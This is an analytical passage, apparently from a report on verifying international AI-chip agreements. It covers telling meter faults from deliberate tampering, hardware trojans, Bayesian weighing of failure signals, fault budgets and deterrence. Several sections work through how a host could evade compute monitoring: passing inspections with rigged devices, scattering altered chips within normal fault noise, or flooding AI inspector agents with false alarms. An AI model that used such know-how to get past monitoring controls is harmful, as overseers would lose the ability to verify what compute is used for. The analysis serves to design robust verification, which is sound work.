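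Delta provides a rough comparison between Nvidia's A100 and newer H100 chips. The least reliable hardware component on the A100s was the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that takes over control tasks from the server's main processor. An A100 server had a GSP error about every 590 hours, and more than 99% of those errors left the GPU unusable until someone reset it or restarted the server. On the H100s, Cui and colleagues recorded only three GSP errors, or one per server every 177,536 hours. They credit better drivers and closer integration of the processors. However, uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per GPU on the H100s.

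Like the A100's GSP, an on-chip usage meter would be a small added processor with its own firmware, so its first version might be just as unreliable. Amazon's cloud division recommends switching the GSP off when stability matters more than speed, but a host under an agreement could not switch off a meter. The 300-fold difference between the two chips means that a failure rate measured on one generation could be badly wrong for the next.

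Small trials would not be enough to measure these rates. Before Lablup's cluster went into full use, tests on two to four servers showed no major problem. With 60 servers, starting a training job took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, because together they overwhelmed the storage system with small requests. The pre-deployment testing that Cankaya recommends should therefore use clusters of realistic size. At that stage the host has nothing to gain from cheating, so testers could count almost every alarm as false.

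## Finding the cause of a suspicious signal

Suppose a server holds eight AI chips, each with a meter that counts its operations. All eight spent last month on the same training job, but one meter counted 30% less than the others. The meter may be faulty, the chip may have done less work, or the host may have slowed the meter so that the chip can exceed its allowance.

Repair technicians have a routine for such cases that starts with the easiest steps. They repeat the test, read the error records, try the chip in another server, compare it with similar chips and finally send it to a laboratory. A verifier could follow the same routine, but technicians assume that nobody is trying to mislead them. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) reports interviews with 19 specialists in another field, the control systems that run factories and waterworks. Eighteen of them had no measure in place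 for telling an attack from a fault or had never come across a reasonably robust one.

### Repeating the test

The host and verifier first run an agreed job with a known number of operations and read the meter again. If the meter undercounts by 30% every time, the cause is permanent and could be either a defect or an alteration. If it counts correctly, the cause was temporary or somebody has undone the interference.

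An intermittent error is more informative than a constant one. Mitra and colleagues warn that a test can take days to catch an error from a defective chip, so the two sides should run the test for a long time and at different temperatures and voltages. If the meter undercounts only above 70°C, a defect is more likely, since a cheat would have little reason to add that limit except to imitate a fault. Tampering is more likely if the meter undercounts only when no inspector is present.

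An altered device might also work normally during a test. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates such an attack on a radiation detector similar to those used on nuclear weapons. Its code duplicated some of the readings, but only during the hour scheduled for the inspection. To detect such attacks, the inspector runs the detector through a secret random series of settings, including false dates and times, before the host has access to it. Afterwards the inspector repeats the series and compares the results. Radioactive decay is random, so the results never match exactly, and the inspector has to choose how large a difference should raise an alarm. A verifier could record a similar baseline for each chip's meter before installation.

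An agreed test job reveals almost nothing about the host's own work. But Dell's *PowerEdge* support page on Nvidia's diagnostic software warns that the tests can miss errors that are rare, slow to appear or specific to one workload. Investigators might then need the job that was running when the error occurred. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* asks customers with a faulty cluster for the exact command that fails, complete logs of the communication between chips, and details of recent changes. A government training a secret model would be reluctant to give a rival this information. The two sides could instead install the suspect chip in the sealed evaluation environment, rerun the host's job there, and release only the meter reading.

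### Reading the error records

When an Nvidia chip has a problem, its driver writes a numbered code, called an Xid, into the server's log. Code 48, for example, means a memory error that the chip could not correct. Lablup relied mainly on these codes to detect failures, though they do not cover every type. Nvidia's *Xid Errors* describes them as a starting point for investigation, because one code can have several causes. A code for an invalid memory request may come from a bug in the user's program, or from a bad connection that garbled a valid request.

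Memory errors or restarts in the same hours as the undercounting would suggest a malfunction. An empty log could result from tampering or from a defect that raises no error message. Because the host runs the server and can add or delete entries, the verifier should give most weight to entries that the host had committed to before the inquiry began.

Logs are more useful for locating a problem than for explaining it. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that collects timing data from every GPU in a training job every 5 to 20 seconds. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang, the tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases and produced a short list that included it in the rest. But the tool looks for the machine holding up the others, so it would presumably pick the same server whether its network card had failed or somebody had unplugged a cable. *Collective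 Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a real case in which the error logs did not immediately reveal the cause. Engineers eventually confirmed that a network card had malfunctioned.

Detailed timing data could show a rival how the host divides a model among its chips. The host could share data from only the suspect server, but then investigators could not tell whether the problem had started elsewhere.

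### Moving the chip

Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), the procedure for returning a faulty GPU, asks customers to reinsert the board, try a known good board in its place, and if possible test the suspect board in a different system. The possible results for the slow meter are:

- **The undercounting follows the chip.** The cause is inside the chip, either a defect or an alteration.
- **It stays with the server and affects the replacement chip.** The power supply, cooling or software may be at fault, or somebody may have hidden a device in the server.
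- **It disappears in both places.** The chip may have had a loose contact, or moving it may have removed the evidence.

These results narrow down where the cause could be, but none of them identifies a motive. The verifier should choose the replacement chip and the second server, because the host could otherwise prepare them to give the result it wants. The host also has to let inspectors see inside the server. In newer systems, several chips may share a board, which makes it harder to move just one.

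### Comparing chips by batch and site

Suppose a wider check finds 12 slow meters among 10,000 chips. Half the chips come from batch A and half from batch B, and each batch is spread evenly over two buildings. If the batch made no difference, the chance of all 12 coming from the same batch would be 2 × (½)¹², or about 1 in 2,000.

If all 12 do come from batch A, something probably happened to that batch before delivery, such as a manufacturing flaw or a backdoor added at the factory. The verifier can check whether batch A chips that belong to other owners also undercount. If they do, the host is unlikely to have altered its own chips after delivery.

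If the 12 come from both batches but sit in the same building, the cause is probably local, such as overheating, a technician's mistake or tampering by the host. Temperature and repair records can help distinguish these causes, but the host supplies the records.

Google uses a similar comparison to separate hardware defects from software bugs in ordinary processors. In an example from Mitra and colleagues, Google suspects a processor core if at least 80% of a machine's system crashes occur on it, and if there are at least five crashes within 30 days, involving at least three operating system functions. A defect usually affects one core, whereas a software bug tends to crash the same function repeatedly. Further tests showed that more than 70% of the suspected cores silently corrupted data. For fewer than 10%, Google found no silent corruption, and the results for the rest were unclear. Testing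 a similar rule for tampering would require confirmed cases, and no agreement has yet produced any.

These comparisons require the host to disclose the serial numbers, locations and repair histories of thousands of chips. A military host might object to this more than to losing one chip, because the records would reveal the size and layout of its data centres.

### Joint custody

In a treaty inquiry, both sides should watch from the moment anyone touches the chip. Otherwise the host could repair an altered meter, or the verifier could plant evidence. In an ordinary repair, the technician can wait to pack and seal the chip until it goes to the laboratory.

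Before the chip leaves, both sides should photograph it, run the test job again, and put their own seals on the container. If the chip has permanent memory, the host can keep a copy of the contents and give the verifier a hash of that copy as a commitment.

Cankaya wants the optical parts of the monitoring system to be easy to swap, so that inspectors can take them to a laboratory at short notice. Taking an AI chip would be a greater loss to the host, since the chip might never come back in working order. Even ordinary returns carry this risk. Despite Google's best efforts, 7% of the chips it sent to vendors for analysis were damaged in transit. A crack from shipping could look like a defect or a failed attempt at tampering, and only the earlier photographs and test results would show that it was new.

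### In the laboratory

The laboratory should leave destructive tests until last. It can first inspect the outside of the chip, take X-ray images and run the chip at different voltages, temperatures and speeds. It can then open the package and look for corrosion, cracked connections, probe marks or cut wires. Finally, it can remove the chip's layers one by one and photograph each under an electron microscope, which makes further electrical tests impossible. If a tamper response has already burned the chip, it may have destroyed much of this evidence.

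Mitra and colleagues warn that aggressive test conditions can make healthy chips fail. The laboratory therefore needs good chips from the same batch to test alongside the suspect one. It also needs the vendor's help, because the vendor has the factory tests and knows what the circuits should do.

Google's returns are the best available evidence of how often such an examination succeeds. In those cases, both the owner and the vendor wanted to find the cause.

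| Result | Share of returned chips | What it would mean in an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| No trouble found: the vendor could not reproduce the failure | 36% | No evidence for either a fault or interference |
| Early-life failure: the chip failed a factory test it had once passed | 29% | The chip got worse after it left the factory, probably by accident, though deliberate overheating might have a similar effect |
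| Test gap fixed: the vendor wrote a new test for a defect that its old tests missed | 18% | Good evidence of a fault, and other chips can take the new test |
| Test gap open: the vendor knew of the gap but had no successful test for it | 10% | A fault is likely, but the vendor cannot yet test other chips for it |
| Damaged on the way to the vendor | 7% | The original cause may be impossible to find |

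Treating "no trouble found" as a sign of cheating would have flagged more than a third of these chips, although nobody suspected Google of tampering with them. The percentages do not describe defective chips in general, because Google returned fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detected and chose those that seemed worth analysing.

Vendors often failed to reproduce an error because logistical, technical and legal obstacles kept them from running Google's full workloads. Some failures came from design bugs instead of damaged hardware. In other cases, Google could not tell which of several connected chips was defective, so it sent healthy ones along with the defective one. Even when the vendor received the right chip, the error could be hard to trace because it might have become visible only billions of clock cycles after the defect caused it. Diagnosis took many engineers several months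 and often failed.

A treaty inquiry might do worse, because the host would hide its workloads and might not want the investigators to succeed. But governments might spend far more on one suspicious chip than a vendor would. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

### Marks of a fault and of interference

Investigators will usually have to combine several pieces of evidence. The table lists the main ones.

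| Mark | Points to a fault | Points to interference | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The error comes and goes on the same chip, whoever is watching | The error stops during inspections | Some defects appear only on one job, which may not run during an inspection |
| Temperature and voltage | The error appears only under certain conditions | The error depends on the date or on a particular command | A cheat could imitate a weak chip |
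| Physical traces | Corrosion, cracked solder, worn parts | Probe marks, cut or added wires | Repairs also leave marks, and an attack through software may leave none |
| Timing | The error has no connection with audits or visits | The error starts just before an audit or after an unexplained visit | Honest maintenance often causes faults |
| Concentration by batch | Other owners' chips from the batch have the same problem | Only the host's chips have it | A factory backdoor would affect every owner |
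| Concentration by site | The errors follow heat, a power problem or an update | The errors follow one team or one restricted room | A careless technician can produce the same pattern |
| Benefit to a cheat | The failure costs the host time or money | The failure hides work or destroys a record | A third party could stage a failure that harms the host |

A cheat would want a meter to undercount. If accidental faults were equally likely to cause undercounting or overcounting, the chance that all 12 faulty meters would undercount is 1 in 4,096. But a defective counter may be more likely to miss signals than to record false ones, in which case 12 undercounting meters would be unsurprising. Testers would need to find out whether defective counters tend to undercount before the meters went into use.

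Conditions before the failure can also help investigators tell tampering from malfunction. *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* applies this idea to sensors on floodgates. Its model includes conditions that make an attack easier, such as easy physical access and missing firmware updates, and conditions that make accidental failure more likely, such as poor maintenance and a lack of shielding against electromagnetic interference. For the suspect chip, investigators would similarly ask who could reach the meter and when anyone last serviced the server. If the server was both poorly maintained and open to anyone, these conditions would fit both explanations.

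### Evidence from independent sensors

A power meter outside the server could quickly narrow down the explanations for the 30% undercount. If the chip drew as much power as its neighbours, it probably did as much work and its operation meter is wrong. If it drew much less power, it may have slowed down because of heat, and its operation meter may be right.

Cameras and access records can show whether anybody opened the server before the undercounting began. Cankaya assumes that monitors would continuously record who enters a data centre and which devices they handle. Network taps are less useful for investigating a single chip because many chips share each tapped link, but they could reveal work that the meters did not count.

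Two sensors give much stronger evidence than one if their failures are independent. Suppose each is out of action 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. The share of time when both are out is

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or 0.0025%,

which is about 13 minutes a year. In a data centre with 12,500 servers, each with such a pair, about 62 servers would be missing their power meter at any moment and another 62 their camera. Both would be out on the same server only about a quarter of the time, anywhere in the building. Even so, somebody checking the whole data centre would see an innocent coincidence fairly often.

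A shared cause can make double failures much more common. If power cuts disable both sensors for 0.1% of the time, they are out together for nearly nine hours a year, at least 40 times as long as before. A faulty update to both has a similar effect. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) represents such common-cause failures as a direct step from both systems working to both having failed. Investigators should therefore look for a shared cause before treating a double failure as suspicious. If they find a power cut, they still have to ask who or what caused it.

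The sensors should have separate power supplies, different manufacturers and updates on different days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* goes further by combining chip features, network taps and analogue sensors with whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. If a power cut disabled the sensors, an engineer could still remember who had entered the server room, although a government could pressure the engineer.

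Independent sensors also make cheating harder, because the host has to fool them all at once. Cankaya points out that an attacker could practise in secret on a copy of the system, so a second sensor with the same weakness may add little protection.

More informative sensors reveal more about the host's work. Cankaya's sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals would send the verifier only an alarm, which protects secrets but leaves investigators with little to examine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the host disclose more about the suspicious area during an investigation than in normal operation.

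### Manufacturing flaws and hardware trojans

If the problem began at the factory, cameras in the data centre will not reveal the cause. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuits during design or production. It might slow a usage meter or give an attacker access to protected data.

A typical manufacturing flaw is a random defect, such as a wire that is too thin. A trojan is a working part of the circuit that may do nothing until a particular event triggers it. A trojan and an honest mistake in the production files would both affect every chip made from them, so the best evidence of intent is what the change does. A random flaw is very unlikely to create a complete circuit that slows the meter on command, but a single wrong connection could be a mistake or sabotage.

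Laboratories can find some of these changes with an electron microscope. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four chips with design files that differed from them in 40 places. They found 37 of the differences among 3.4 million logic cells, the small building blocks of a circuit. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features, and the method also raised 360 false alarms there. Dust or debris caused 161 false alarms across all four chips.

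Some changes would be invisible even in perfect images of this kind. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method and found all the planted differences, but they also found pairs of cells that look the same and do opposite things. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs that their method could not tell apart. In a processor design that they did not manufacture, swapping a few such cells disabled the access controls. Designers can avoid these cells with less than 0.05% overhead in area, speed and power, but this doesn't help with chips that already exist.

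AI chips have much smaller features than any of those four chips, and Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink. Their prediction is reasonable, but they had only one 28-nanometre design to study, so they have not measured this trend.

AI chips are also far larger. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph just under 1 mm² of the 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to photograph one layer of an 800 mm² AI chip, and modern chips have up to 100 layers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using many microscopes at once, scanning only the important components, and preparing a different layer on each of many identical chips. The last method needs many chips with the same alteration, so it would work for a trojan that affects a whole batch but not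 for a chip that the host had altered individually.

The laboratory also needs something trustworthy to compare the images with. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the usual choice, a "golden chip" that is known to be correct and free of malicious changes. If the verifier suspects the host of altering a chip after delivery, another chip from the same batch may be good enough. But if the verifier suspects the factory, every chip made there is suspect, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out. The laboratory would then have to compare the images with the design files, which the chip company may not want to release. A government that distrusts the company would also have to check the design for backdoors.

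Electrical tests leave the chip intact and cost much less than imaging, but they can miss a trojan that rarely activates. Microscopes that detect chemical differences in the silicon can reveal some changes that don't show in ordinary images, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. Cankaya quotes a review of nuclear arms control technology that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

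A laboratory can therefore find a trojan, but it cannot prove that a chip has none. It may still be able to explain why the meter undercounts. If it finds a cracked connection that opens above 70°C and makes the meter miss 30% of the operations, the crack accounts for the undercount. The chip could also contain a trojan, but the undercount would no longer be evidence of one.

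## How much a signal proves when a cheat could hide among faults

Most failed chips will never reach a laboratory, and some that do will stay unexplained, like the third of Google's returned chips whose failure the vendor could not reproduce. The verifier still has to decide how suspicious to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

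odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false.

### One failed chip

All the figures in this example are illustrative. A host has 1,000,000 chips, and ordinary faults cause 0.5% of unaltered chips to give a warning signal each year. The verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that the host has secretly altered 1,000 of its chips. An altered chip has a 10% chance of giving a signal each year.

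Now one chip gives a signal. The chance that this chip is altered works out as follows:

1. Before the signal, the chance was 5% × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.005%, or odds of about 1 to 20,000.
2. The likelihood ratio is 10% ÷ 0.5% = 20.
3. After the signal, the odds are 20 to 20,000, or 1 to 1,000. That is a chance of about 0.1%.

The signal is 20 times as likely from an altered chip, but unaltered chips are so much more common that an ordinary fault explains the signal 99.9% of the time. The chance that the host is cheating rises only from 5% to 5.1%, because a fleet with 1,000 altered chips gives only 2% more signals than one with none.

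Two rival governments would not agree on the 5% chance of cheating. If the verifier put it at 50%, the failed chip would still have only a 1% chance of having been altered. The two sides can agree on the likelihood ratio without agreeing on the chance of cheating. The ratio compares how often altered and unaltered chips give the signal, and they can measure the rate for unaltered chips in advance by testing how often those chips fail. The rate for altered chips is harder to measure, since a host would look for a way of tampering that rarely gives a signal. If altered chips gave signals just as often as unaltered ones, the ratio would be 1 and a signal would not be evidence of tampering.

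Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose inspectors open the chip and find a kind of cut wire that is 10,000 times as common in altered chips as in chips that failed by accident. The odds of tampering rise from 1:1,000 to 10:1, or a 91% chance. But multiplying is valid only if the two pieces of evidence have no other cause in common. A clumsy repair, for example, could have both cut the wire and caused the signal.

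### Counting signals across a fleet or a site

A verifier could also track the fleet's total number of signals instead of checking each chip. An honest fleet would give an average of 5,000 signals a year, with a standard deviation (the typical random variation) of about 71. The 1,000 altered chips would give about 100 signals instead of the 5 they would have given by accident, raising the total by 95.

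That is 1.3 standard deviations. An honest fleet has a year at least that bad about once every 11 years, so the total alone would not reveal the cheating. A count of exactly 5,095 would raise the verifier's suspicion from 5% to only about 11%.

Waiting helps a little, since over five years the excess would grow to 475 signals, or three standard deviations. But the verifier could attribute that excess to cheating only if it knew the innocent failure rate almost exactly. If the true rate were 0.51% instead of 0.5%, an honest fleet would produce slightly more extra signals than the cheat does. Published failure rates for AI chips are far less precise than that.

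The result is very different if all 1,000 altered chips are at one site of 10,000 chips. A site that size with no altered chips would produce about 50 signals a year, with a standard deviation of 7. This one would produce about 145. The excess is the same 95 signals, but it is now about 13 standard deviations, which independent faults would almost never produce.

A verifier that watches many sites needs a higher threshold, because each site could raise a false alarm. If it watched 100 sites and investigated every one whose count had only a 1% chance of arising from faults alone, it would investigate about one honest site a year. A threshold of 79 signals would reduce this to about one a century, and the site with 145 signals would still be far above it.

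The host could respond by scattering the altered chips. With ten at each of 100 sites, each site would give only about one extra signal a year. But chips that train a model together exchange so much data that scattering them makes a secret training run much slower or easier to notice on the network. Scattering is less of an obstacle to running many separate copies of a forbidden model.

### When innocent faults arrive together

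These calculations assume that faults are independent, but real faults often aren't. Suppose innocent signals come in bursts of ten, perhaps because each cooling problem affects several servers. The average number of signals stays the same, but the standard deviation is about three times as large. The cheat's 95 extra signals then amount to only 0.4 standard deviations for the fleet and about 4 for the single site.

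Bursts also make very high counts more common than the usual bell curve predicts, so four standard deviations is less conclusive than it may sound. With the threshold at 79 signals, about 13 of the 100 honest sites would exceed it each year. To return to less than one false alarm a century, the verifier would have to raise the threshold to just over 150, and would then detect the altered site only about four times in ten.

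Counting incidents instead of chips would recover much of what the verifier has lost. Ten chips that fail within an hour of a cooling fault would count as one incident. An honest site would have about five incidents a year, so 100 altered chips failing on different days would be obvious. A careful host might try to make its altered chips fail together during a real heatwave, but it would have to control when they give signals.

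Faults can also cluster by production batch or software version, so the verifier should compare a suspicious site only with sites whose chips are from the same batch, are the same age and run the same driver.

### What a clean sample shows

Random checks of records have a similar weakness. The formula for finding at least one false record also shows that if *n* checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that the share of false records is below about 3 ÷ *n*. In the table below, the first two columns come from the sampling table in Cankaya's paper, and the other two show what would happen if 0.5% of checks on an honest host failed by accident.

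| Checks | If all are clean, 95% confidence that violations are below | Accidental failures to expect | Chance that an honest host passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 15 | 1 in 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 50 | Practically zero |

A run of 3,000 clean checks would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, but an honest host that fails 0.5% of checks by accident would fail about 15 of them and would almost never pass all 3,000. The verifier would have to subtract the accidental failures, which weakens the bound. If both sides know that the accidental rate is exactly 0.5%, 15 failures in 3,000 checks put the bound at about 0.27%. Getting it back to 0.1% would take roughly 16,000 checks.

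If both sides know only that the accidental failure rate is between 0.2% and 0.8%, extra checks eventually stop helping. Even if 0.5% of records fail across millions of checks, up to 0.3% of the records could be false, because accidents may account for only 0.2%. Sampling therefore works well only if both sides know the accidental failure rate.

Cankaya also explicitly assumes that every check finds a flaw if there is one. If a check finds only half of the flaws, 3,000 clean checks put the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

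The problem gets worse as the verifier runs more checks. Cankaya estimates what a verifier could learn from zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing the data. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, setting aside 100 would allow about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. After a day without a failed proof, the verifier could put the violation rate at no more than 0.028%, despite having checked only one request in 1.6 million. But if ordinary faults caused one proof in 10,000 to fail, an honest host would have at least one failed proof on about two days in three.

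Assuming no accidental failures is more reasonable for records than for chips, because the host can keep spare copies of its data.

### The penalty needed to deter a cheat

Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced the idea of a cheat who wants to avoid being caught. They were studying cryptographic protocols in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Each protocol has a deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1. If a party tries a cheat that would succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties catch it with a probability of at least ε × *p*. Aumann and Lindell expect a cheat to weigh this risk against the benefit. Cankaya writes the condition for deterrence as

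chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

In this theory, detection means that the honest parties know who cheated. Aumann and Lindell require every protocol to be "detection accurate", so that it almost never labels an honest party a cheat. They call this crucial because a cheat could otherwise blame an anomaly in the protocol. Cryptographic software can meet this requirement, but a tamper sensor cannot if heat can also trigger it.

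They also explain why they do not accept a statistical pattern as proof. A party that is supposed to send a random 0 or 1 but always sends 1 is cheating, but an honest party would also send 1 half the time, so no single run proves cheating. A slightly high count of failed chips is also this weaker, statistical kind of evidence.

Their paper considers the malfunction excuse in the case of a computer that crashes halfway through a protocol. Their basic definition may count this as cheating. They argue that an honest party can save its data to disk before each message and resume after a restart, so a crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment would be very suspicious. They also offer a definition that never counts stopping as cheating, but it needs stronger cryptography. Similar reasoning supports Cankaya's rule that a host fails if it cannot produce its data.

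For hardware, the condition needs another factor, the chance that the verifier can attribute a detected signal to cheating firmly enough to impose a penalty:

chance of detection × chance of attribution × penalty > gain

With 90% detection and certain attribution, the penalty must exceed about 1.1 times the gain from cheating to deter it. If attribution succeeds only 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed about 11 times the gain. Raising detection to 100% would lower this to 10 times, while raising attribution to 20% would lower it to 5.6 times. A verifier in this position should spend money on identifying the causes of anomalies before buying more sensors.

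The gain in this condition counts in full, because a host that has trained a forbidden model will probably still have a copy after the verifier catches it. Aumann and Lindell also define a stronger version of their guarantee, in which a cheat who is caught learns nothing, and they compare the weaker version to letting a bank robber keep the money. A treaty could probably offer only the weaker version.

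Punishing every signal would not solve the problem, because a host that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to behave. Deterrence depends on how much cheating raises the chance of a penalty. If a cheat faces a 9% chance and an honest host faces 4%, cheating adds only 5 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain to deter cheating.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a related problem in cyberattacks. In the model, a defender sees a noisy signal about which of several attackers struck and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. Reducing false alarms improves deterrence, but detecting more attacks can weaken it if the attackers are hard to identify. This could happen in a chip agreement if a new sensor produced so many unexplained alarms that the verifier stopped responding to a type of alarm it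 used to take seriously.

Baliga and colleagues also find that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, it attracts more of the suspicion, so the others can attack at less risk. Similarly, a third country could sabotage an agreement most easily when the verifier already suspected the host.

### How much cheating a fault budget allows

A fault budget is an agreed number of unexplained failures that a host may have in a period before further steps follow. One way to set it is to decide how often an honest host may exceed it by accident. For the fleet of 1,000,000 chips, with independent faults at a known rate of 0.5%, the results are as follows:

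| Chance that an honest host exceeds the budget in a year | Budget (signals a year) | Chance that a host with 1,000 altered chips exceeds it | Number of altered chips with an even chance of staying within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,090 | 53% | 950 |
| 5% | 5,116 | 38% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 5,164 | 17% | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 5,218 | 4% | 2,300 |

A cheat therefore has an even chance of hiding about 1,700 altered chips for a year under a budget that an honest host would exceed once a century. If these were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the former US reporting rule. The same number of chips five times as fast would exceed that threshold.

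A separate budget for each site makes it harder to hide altered chips. If each site of 10,000 chips may have up to 78 signals, the host has an even chance of hiding only about 300 altered chips at any one site. To be reasonably safe, it would have to spread 1,700 altered chips over a few dozen sites, which is awkward for a single training run. An agreement that limits training should probably have both kinds of budget.

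These amounts depend heavily on the assumptions. For the budget of 5,164 signals:

- If the altered chips give a signal only 1% of the time, instead of 10%, the host has an even chance of hiding about 33,000 of them.
- If innocent signals come in bursts of ten, the budget has to rise to about 5,500 to keep the same false alarm rate, and there is room for about 5,500 altered chips.
- If the host invents faults during the trial period, so that the parties agree on a normal rate of 0.55%, there is room for about 7,000.

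The quality of the tampering matters most, and the verifier can't measure it. Invented faults are easier to prevent, because the parties could base the normal fault rate on chips that the verifier bought and tested itself, or on the records of many owners. In the online comments on Cankaya's paper, one reader suspects that the host could game the fault budget, the sampling and the way it groups requests into batches.

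### A dispute about false positives

The same 2026 discussion contains the most direct objection to assuming that covert adversaries are easy to deter. Cankaya proposes inspector agents, AI programs that read the challenged records and judge whether the work was allowed. One commenter expects these agents to flag so many innocent requests that a cheating host could persuade the verifier to ignore their flags.

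A second commenter goes further and argues that catching a cheat once is enough only if a flag means cheating. If it doesn't, the host no longer needs to avoid the checks. It can keep its violations within the normal level of false alarms and wait for the verifier to get used to those alarms and start ignoring anomalies. The commenter also disagrees with Cankaya's decision to treat the investigation as a partly political matter outside the paper's scope, arguing that the detector's false positive rate is a technical number that limits how well any later procedure can attribute a flag to cheating or malfunction.

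One reply to the objection is to use rules that need no judgement. Cankaya calls checking whether a model is on an approved list an unambiguous and deterministic task, and an exact rerun can show whether that model produced the recorded output. Earlier in the thread, the second commenter accepts that inference can be repeated exactly, but does not accept that training can. This reply works for a rule about which models a host may run, but a ban on certain uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, would still require someone to judge what a conversation was for.

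A verifier could also accept some hidden cheating. Cankaya wants evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, and the noise can hide only a limited amount. Whether 1,700 chips are too few to matter depends on the rule. Cankaya doesn't say how much covert computing would be consequential, and asks readers for their views.

The strongest reply is that an investigation can produce new evidence. In the fleet example, about 100 of the 5,095 chips that gave a signal are altered, or 2%, so the signal proves almost nothing about any single chip. But suppose a laboratory can prove tampering in 40% of the altered chips it examines. If the verifier picks about 380 of the 5,095 chips at random for examination, it has a 95% chance of proving tampering in at least one, even though the total number of failures looked normal. If it picked from all the host's chips instead, it would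 need about 7,500 examinations, 20 times as many, for the same chance.

Laboratory examination doesn't entirely remove the commenter's problem. If the laboratory wrongly found tampering in one honest chip in 1,000, then 380 examinations a year would lead to at least one false accusation in nearly one year in three. A second laboratory could check each finding, provided it didn't make the same mistakes. The commenter is right that the detector limits what a verifier can conclude from alarms alone, but wrong that it limits every later procedure. Cost is more likely to be the practical limit, since engineers can spend months on a single chip.

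### Punishing on noisy evidence

The verifier would also have to keep paying for those examinations, although 98% of the examined chips would be honest. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, deal with this problem. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s. In an ordinary statistical test, an inspector can raise a false alarm or miss a violation. An inspection game extends this test by including the other side's choice of whether to cheat, which may take the inspector's strategy into account.

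Suppose each yearly examination costs the verifier 1 unit, has a 95% chance of detecting any cheating, and prevents a loss of 50 units when it succeeds. The examination is worth its cost only if the chance of cheating is above about 2%. If the verifier thinks cheating is less likely than that, it saves money by skipping the examination. But a host that expects the verifier to skip it has a reason to cheat. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the host cheats in about 2% of years and the verifier skips some of the examinations.

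The verifier can do better by committing itself in advance to a fixed number of examinations. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal as a scheme that induces legal behaviour. If deterrence reduces the prior chance of cheating from 5% to 0.5%, the chance that a failed chip is altered falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Anyone who judges the examinations by how many cheats they find will then think them a waste of money.

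Researchers have also studied how rivals can cooperate for years when none can see exactly what the others are doing. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models companies that secretly agree to produce less so that prices stay high. A low price could mean that a member had cheated by producing more, or that customers were buying less. The companies cooperate while the price stays above a threshold. If it falls below, they all compete for a fixed period and then cooperate again.

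If a cartel's threat of price wars deters all cheating, then every price war that occurs is caused by weak demand. The companies know this but still carry out the punishment, because cheating would be profitable otherwise. An agreement on chips could similarly impose a temporary penalty whenever a host exceeded its fault budget, without deciding whether the host had cheated.

With the table's 5% fault budget, altering 1,000 chips raises the chance of exceeding the budget from 5% to 38%. To deter this, the punishment has to be about three times what the host would gain by cheating. An honest host would also be punished one year in 20, losing an average of 15% of that gain per year. With the 1% budget, the punishment has to be about 6.4 times the gain, but an honest host is punished so rarely that its average yearly loss falls to 6% of the gain.

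Later theory supports the stricter standard of evidence. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) found that in the arrangement with the least loss for honest members, each period ends either with the harshest punishment available or with a fresh start. Pearce explains, in a passage quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), that this is because a milder punishment has to cover a wider range of evidence, which is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

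This advice fits chips less well than cartels. It assumes that the most extreme evidence is also the most incriminating, which is true in the table because the faults there are independent. When faults cluster, the highest count may come from a broken cooling system that makes 5,000 enclosures erase their keys in an hour. A rule that reserved its harshest punishment for the highest counts would then mainly punish honest hosts that had accidents. The verifier would have to exclude incidents with a confirmed cause before comparing the count with the budget, and the host would have a strong incentive to get its own failures excluded.

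## How nuclear inspectors have treated broken seals and lost records

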